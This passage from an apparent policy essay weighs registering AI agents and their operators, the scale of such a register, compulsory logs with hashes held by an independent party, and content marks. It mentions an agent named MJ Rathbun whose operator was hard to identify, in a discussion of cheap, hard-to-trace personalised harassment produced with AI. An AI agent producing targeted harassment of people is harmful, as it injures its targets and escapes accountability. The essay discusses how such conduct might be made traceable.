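Registration raises a similar problem. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable, and that platforms must enforce. GitHub could, for example, require a verified owner for every agent's account and disclose the name only to a court. That might have identified MJ Rathbun's operator. But an operator could avoid the rule by registering the agent as a person, and the obvious way to stop this is to verify everyone. People who contribute to open-source software under a pseudonym would then lose much of the protection it gives them,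 even if they run no agents.

A register of every agent would also be enormous. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. It would be more practical to register the organisations that deploy agents and leave each to keep track of its own agents.

Compulsory logs are most justified for organisations whose agents can change other people's systems, publish in public or spend money. These organisations could keep the logs themselves for a fixed period of more than six months, lodge hashes with an independent party and disclose the contents only under a court order. An agent that only drafts text for its user to review needs much less logging, because the user decides what to send and can answer for it. Marks would still be useful in the many cases where people only want to know whether AI was involved.

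This wouldn't catch someone who runs an open-weight model at home and publishes anonymously. People could write anonymous attacks long before AI, but they had to spend time researching each target. Shambaugh argues that personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". Marks and compulsory logs would do little to make it harder to produce.
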